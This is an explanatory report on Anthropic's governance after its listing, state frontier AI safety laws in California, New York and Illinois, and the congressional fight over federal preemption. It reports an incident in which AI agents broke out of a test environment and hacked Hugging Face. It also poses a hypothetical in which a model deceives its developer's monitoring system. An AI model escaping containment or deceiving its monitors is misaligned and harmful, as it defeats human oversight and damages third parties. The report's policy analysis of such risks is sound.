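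The missing supermajority threshold matters a lot because Anthropic's seven co-founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote. It is unclear whether their votes count toward the supermajority. If they do, the co-founders would need about a third of the other votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, or about 70% to reach an 85% threshold.

Anthropic added a more specific check on the trust when it went public. One of the trust's four directors is called "designated". If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Employees vote through Class E stock, which the co-founders do not receive.

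Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, which can resist the trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). This exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

The trust can therefore fill three seats on its own. The co-founders' votes decide another three, including the one that preferred shareholders used to fill. The trust can fill the seventh only if the nominating committee or the employees agree.

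### How a board vote could go

Suppose management wants to release a model that the trust's appointees consider too dangerous, and the board votes on it. The result depends on who is in the room:

| Situation | For release | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every seat filled, the trust's four appointees united | 3 | 4 | The board blocks the release |
| One trust seat vacant, as in October 2026 | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie and the release goes ahead |
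| Every seat filled, one trust appointee sides with management | 4 | 3 | The release goes ahead |

The tie-break rule comes from the charter that loops examined before the listing, and the current charter may differ. If the rule is unchanged, leaving a trust seat vacant helps management as much as winning a vote.

The trustees themselves do not vote in any of these cases. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust can do so only through its directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. A release might never come to a board vote.

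The trustees can replace an appointee who sides with management. This would probably take longer than releasing a model, and employees may have the final say if the appointee holds the designated seat. The threat of removal could still influence a director, but only if the director thinks the trustees are paying attention.

The trust's appointees have more power over large, slow decisions. Delaware law requires both the board and the shareholders to approve most mergers, so four appointees voting together could stop a sale of the company even if every founder wanted it. They could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. OpenAI's directors used the same power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026) uses that episode in *As Anthropic Goes Public* to ask who can really say no when the mission and commercial interests conflict.

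### The founders' share and what follows it

The co-founders vote through Class F, a single share held by a company they own together. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders still in that company. Selling more stock does not dilute it.

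Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together the founders own roughly 9% of the company, so most of their voting power has no matching economic stake. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% without losing the special share. Anthropic says it chose the arrangement because the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

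Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This slows a hostile takeover, because an outsider cannot replace every director at one annual meeting, but it also makes the board less responsive to ordinary shareholders. The Class T share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no duty to the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though the new holder could choose most of the directors who interpret them.

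### The listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft filing for its stock market listing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in June 2026. In September it asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It published its full filing on 26 October. The SEC declared the final version effective on 18 November, which allowed the sale to proceed but was not a judgement on the company's governance. Trading began the next day, and the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

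Anthropic's public offering totaled $93.5 billion, up from the $81.3 billion that news outlets reported on the first day, because the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest, according to Anthropic (2026). Buyers got only about 6% of the company.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid the same $83 a share as the public. All seven make chips or memory or rent out computing power, so more than a fifth of the money in the two sales came from the industry that Anthropic depends on for its computers.

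### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Directors owe buyers of Class A shares the same loose balancing duty as at any public benefit corporation. Federal securities law also lets these buyers sue if the filing contained a material falsehood or left out something important. This covers Anthropic's statements about safety as well as its accounts. But these lawsuits compensate investors for losses on their shares, so they do little for anyone else a model harms.

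In its filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Many safety researchers consider this one of the most dangerous steps a developer could take. If he is right, a director who wanted to delay it would have to go against what the company has told investors it must do to survive.

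Anthropic also presents lawsuits, new regulation and trouble with the government as business risks. Hoffman and colleagues put "Trump risk" in their headline next to founder control and losses. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. New rules could delay Anthropic's products but could also restrain its rivals, and the company has drafted a federal bill of its own.

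### Whether such structures last

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for a process that pushes companies with social goals toward pure profit. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid harming people. A bidder who does not care about the harm can offer shareholders more than the current price, because the company will earn more once it stops avoiding the harm. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will not determine the outcome, so they sell. The new owner then drops the restraint, even if most shareholders wanted to keep it.

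*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) applied this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, and was sceptical that unusual corporate structures can withstand pressure to make a profit. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor who has also studied the problem, discussed the filing with Frazier in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026). They treat Anthropic as an experiment in corporate governance, which seems right, since no company of this size has tried anything like it.

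Anthropic has closed the route that Hart and Zingales describe. A bidder who bought every Class A share still could not choose a director unless the founders or the trust cooperated. Amazon, Google and the other strategic partners have no votes to threaten the board with, and the trustees have no shares whose price could influence their decisions. Ordinary listed companies have no comparable protections.

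The pressure can still come from suppliers and others the company cannot do without. The two share sales brought in about $118 billion for Anthropic, but that money and its earlier cash together cannot cover its future computing leases, so it has to keep its revenue growing whoever sits on the board. A supplier that is also a shareholder has reason to dislike a long pause, since Anthropic would buy fewer chips and its shares would probably fall.

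Employees are the other example, and harder to judge. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. They would still hold the rest, so a decision to withhold a profitable model would cost many of them a great deal. They may also vote on the designated director. But many people joined Anthropic because of its mission, and if management abandoned that mission, they could leave or side with the trust. The revolt at OpenAI shows that staff can defeat a board, but we can't infer from it which side Anthropic's staff would take.

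### The safety policy and other tests

Anthropic's record partly supports both views. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to hold back more capable models until it had safeguards to match. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

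The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said governments had not acted as it had hoped and the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear-cut than it had expected. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety plans and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

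Critics can fairly call this drift. The promise to pause was the most expensive part of the policy, and Anthropic gave it up as pausing was becoming more costly and more likely to be necessary. But the company's argument would be reasonable even for a developer with no investors, so we cannot infer from the change alone that money was the cause. In the same week, Anthropic put government business at risk by refusing the Pentagon's demand to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, a decision that a simple drift toward profit would not explain.

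The trust did not control the board when either decision was made, because its appointees became a majority only in April. The trust still had a say on the policy, because changes needed the approval of the board, which had to consult the trustees first. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or blocking a major decision.

The listing is the better test so far. Delaware law requires a board to approve changes to a company's charter, and gives a class of shareholders a vote on changes that harm its rights. So the trust's appointees, and probably the trustees too, had a chance to resist the check on the designated seat. They may have thought it a sensible safeguard against a self-appointing body making a bad choice, or a reasonable concession for keeping the other three seats. Either way, when Anthropic went public, the trust had less freedom to choose its fourth director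 than before.

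## State safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because no law had required the promise. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and follow them, and a state attorney general can sue a company that doesn't. All three laws derive from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They make companies disclose more, but they don't let states block the release of a dangerous model.

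### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required their developers to:

- be able to shut down training and every copy of the model they controlled
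- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

The attorney general could have sought damages, court orders and fines tied to the cost of training. A company that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

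Wiener had already softened the bill by then. The April 2024 version would have created a state body to oversee the development of these models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). In July, Anthropic asked him to drop that body and to have the state penalise companies after harm occurred instead of policing their safety plans beforehand. He accepted much of this. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it.

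OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should make rules with national security implications and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Meta gives away some of its models and feared liability for what other people did with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups, few of which could have afforded to train a covered model. Elon Musk supported it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

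The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety measures and officials get ways to check. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure duties based on the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis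 by the California Legislature, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, including Encode, which OpenAI later subpoenaed.

Wiener did not carry SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its damages into SB 53. Those parts had most worried Meta and the investors. Victims can still sue under other laws, but SB 53 gives them no new claim. Wiener also dropped the shutdown requirement. Critics had complained that nobody can switch off a model once outsiders have copies, although SB 1047's final text covered only the copies a developer controlled.

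Wiener's July version of the bill required audits from 2030, and that requirement lasted until lawmakers removed it in amendments on 5 September 2025. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying. That is plausible, since trade groups representing Google, Meta and others were fighting the bill. But no public document shows which company asked for the audits to be removed, and Newsom, whose signature Wiener needed, may have wanted them removed anyway.

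Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees and some contractors and advisers. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

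Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the September amendments, but OpenAI did not. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. It got a small part of what it wanted, because California may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

The bill passed 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Meta then called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz praised its treatment of startups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop models.

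### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it. Their version banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

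Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes to the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI bill. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it afterwards, and Hochul has used these "chapter amendments" more than any predecessor, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. She signed RAISE on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

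The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it with language taken largely word for word from SB 53. It dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that negotiators quietly removed an audit requirement after months of talks "featuring heavy industry influence". Hochul demonstrably asked for changes, but it is less clear which companies persuaded her, and of what. OpenAI and Anthropic both voiced support when she signed and also asked for a federal law.

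New York made concessions but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature, and that power could eventually matter more than the fines.

### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois legislators considered two very different bills in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could have met the publication requirement by accepting EU safety rules or signing a suitable federal agreement, much as OpenAI had proposed in California. Wired reported in April 2026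 that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

The other bill, SB 315, started from California's text and added annual audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. NYU Stern describes a fierce tech lobby against the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

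OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 to supporting a law with one of its main features, partly because the laws had become much milder. The Illinois law imposes no duty of reasonable care, and its fines are small. Its auditors check whether a company has followed the law and its own safety plan, and they don't have to decide whether a model is safe. Anthropic's position moved less, from qualified approval in 2024 to open support. Google and Meta have mostly let trade associations speak for them on state bills, so it is hard to tell how much their own views have changed.

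The auditor can't have a financial stake in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. It sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants.

### The laws side by side

The New York column follows the amended act. The Illinois column follows the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it.

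| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; safety plan and audits January 2028 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly revenue | No test | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties |
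| Must publish | Safety protocol, audit report | Safety plan, report on each new model | Safety plan, report on each new model | Safety plan, report on each new model, audit report |
| Incident report due | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees, some contractors and advisers | Employees who handle incident risk | No special rules | Employees who handle incident risk |
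| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the emergency agency for registration |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The safety plan, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework, must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the security of its models and the use of outside evaluators. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

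Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety plan, which makes a voluntary commitment close to a legal duty. But the developer writes the plan and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have prevented a change like the one Anthropic made to its scaling policy in February 2026.

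### One incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary internal use, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody has been hurt. This counts as a "critical safety incident" under all three laws. If Illinois's reporting duty is in force by then, the developer owes these reports:

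- New York's new office must hear by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.
- Illinois has the same deadline, but the report goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- California's Office of Emergency Services must hear by 16 March.

If the developer also finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

If the company tells nobody, it could owe at most $1 million in each state for a first failure to report, or $3 million in total. If it had broken the New York and Illinois laws before, the maximum would be $7 million. That is 1.4% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, or $7 million roughly every nine minutes.

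An attorney general might count several violations, for example if the company also lied publicly about the incident. Bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits could cost far more than the fines. But a company that expected to lose billions by delaying a model would have little reason to worry about the fines. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to large developers.

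### What has happened under SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of the three in force so far. Large developers have published safety plans under it, and no attorney general had publicly announced a fine by early December 2026. The number of incidents companies have reported is not public because California keeps the reports confidential. The state's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027.

The Midas Project, the small watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed, made the best-known accusation of a violation. In February 2026 it said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's safety plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy. The two sides therefore disagree about the wording of a plan that OpenAI wrote itself.

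A more serious test came when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents coordinated the break-in, according to a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Pho reported that the state said the incident did not have to be reported under SB 53. Under the statute, losing control of a model counts only if someone is injured or killed, and deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke it. New York and Illinois copied both definitions, so their laws probably would not have required a report either.

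Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a good case, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a model acting on its own demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Hundreds of agents hacking another company would plausibly qualify.

Newsom has since moved some way towards that bill. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of what he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November his administration recommended compulsory outside testing and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the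 Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. On the first day of their new session in December, legislators introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight.

### The case for state laws, and against fifty of them

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues for starting with disclosure. Officials may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early and leave the public exposed if they wait, and a law like SB 53 produces evidence in the meantime. The report also accepts that California needs better incident reporting and stronger outside assessment. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is not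 wholly detached, but the Hugging Face case supports its point about incident reporting. Disclosure laws also help careful companies a little, because rivals can no longer keep their safety practices entirely secret.

The industry's main objection is that companies will have to follow a different law in every state. Levi and colleagues, corporate lawyers at Skadden, describe an "emerging patchwork". Other corporate lawyers disagree. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model. The statutes mostly support this second view. A developer that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will meet most of the other two states' requirements, and only a handful of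 companies are large enough to face the full set of duties.

The objection is stronger against laws that states have not passed yet. Nothing obliges a fourth state to copy the first three, and New York's office could write rules that conflict with California's. Emergency shutdown powers would make the problem worse, since California could switch off a model that people use in every other state. A single federal rule would avoid this, and the three laws allow for one. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois must accept one, but only if it also requires independent audits.

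## The fight in Congress over federal rules and state laws

Congress could replace the California, New York and Illinois laws with a single federal law. AI companies and their allies have wanted this since at least 2025, but Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Most of the debate has been about whether federal law should preempt state laws. In 2025, Republicans first proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. About a year and a half later, all three main bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force.

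### Why preemption became the bargain

Frontier developers sell the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. Companies can tolerate the three existing state laws, but they can't plan for ten or twenty more, which only Congress can prevent.

State governments have the only binding safety rules, and they would be giving them up for a promise of federal ones. Preemption can take effect the day a president signs a bill, but a federal regulator would still have to hire staff and write rules, and a later administration could decline to enforce them. If that happened, the states could no longer step in.

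Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a federal law probably needs support from both Republicans who want to preempt state laws and Democrats who want binding rules. The obvious deal is to do both in one law. The proposals since 2025 differ mainly in how much state power they would remove and how much federal regulation they would put in its place.

### The ten-year moratorium and Trump's order

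In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Republicans had put it in President Trump's tax and spending bill because budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore changed the moratorium so that states would have to comply with it to receive federal money for extending broadband, as the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*.

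The moratorium on state AI laws would have given states no federal safety rules in exchange. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year version with exemptions for subjects such as child safety, then moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since even Ted Cruz, the committee chair who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. But the vote showed that senators would not take away the states' powers without offering something in return.

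The states' plans were fairly mild at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill in autumn 2025 but gave up. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order telling the US attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list risked losing some of their broadband money. The order could not override state laws itself, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would.

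The task force would find it hard to challenge laws like SB 53, California's transparency law. It would have to persuade a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal law, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law that SB 53 could conflict with. An argument based on interstate commerce also looked weak after 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in force in December.

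### The Obernolte–Trahan bargain

Administration officials spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws, according to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI. The administration's attitude to AI safety changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after the announcement.

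On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, joined by two more members from each party. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks much like those in SB 53, and would fine them up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

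In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people and companies use the models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that laws on companion chatbots and generally applicable laws would survive, but that the three frontier safety laws might not. Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" those three laws, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards instead.

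The federal draft would require companies to report a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That wording would plausibly have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents later that summer, which California's law did not. But the draft left out models that deceive their own developers, which the state laws include.

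Safety groups objected mostly to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify blocking state safeguards. Bullock similarly considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but still harmful on balance unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

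The sponsors could reply that three years is much shorter than ten and that the ban would end automatically. But three years is a long time in AI, and a Congress that had already preempted state laws once could easily extend the ban.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised this unusual speed. The same six members backed the bill, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

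The bill covered any developer that had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. But its heavier duties depended on how much a company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous three years, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This fixes a weakness in the state laws, which use revenue instead. A startup that had spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing yet would escape most of SB 53.

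The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. No state has that power. The think tank also said the bill's preemption was narrower than in June. Federal rules would displace state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states free to regulate deployment and use. The New York and Illinois laws deal almost entirely with those three displaced subjects, however, so states would lose the powers they had used to regulate frontier developers and keep powers they had mostly not used.

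The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued that one national standard would spare developers from having to follow fifty sets of rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, one sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed to add language on keeping models contained and to hold a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

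### The Senate draft and the coalition letter

Senators from both parties hoped to introduce a separate bill within days, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report, says the draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

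In 2025 Republicans had offered the states nothing, but the Senate draft included a duty similar to one in SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. None of the three state laws contains such a duty, so the draft was tougher in this respect than the laws it would have displaced.

Many safety groups still would not give up state laws in exchange for federal standards. On 16 September a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The groups warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They said the least they would expect was safety standards that the government sets and can enforce, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Encode to the socially conservative Institute for Family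 Studies, which gave Republicans less reason to dismiss the letter as a Democratic campaign.

The groups' position is easier to defend on audits and standards than on preemption. A federal law stronger than every state law would make the country safer on the day it passed, even with preemption. But nobody can judge a federal regulator before it exists, and preemption would remove the state laws, the only fallback if the regulator turned out to be timid or underfunded.

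On the day of the letter, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a similar appeal to House leaders, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Neither appeal produced a vote. By 9 October, a reported bill from John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was still far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). This was presumably the bill described in September.

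### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing lawmakers a confidential bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Politico said the wording resembled California's.

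The evaluation procedure was more contentious than the harm thresholds. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. But according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The July FRONTIER Act would not have let evaluators certify themselves.

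Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly shop around among the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies had good commercial reasons to rate them generously. Auditors under Illinois's law have a similar incentive, but that law at least requires the developer to publish a version of their report.

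To block a model, Commerce would have to ask a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so their expertise would carry no special weight. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't require the judge to consider the harm of releasing the model.

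Both FRONTIER and Anthropic's bill would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI and spare laws on child safety, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that Anthropic's bill would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model. A federal power to seek such an order would be new, and a state court might never have granted one. But Calvin's worry looked better founded a month later, when Newsom's administration recommended emergency shutdown powers for California that Anthropic's draft would have forbidden.

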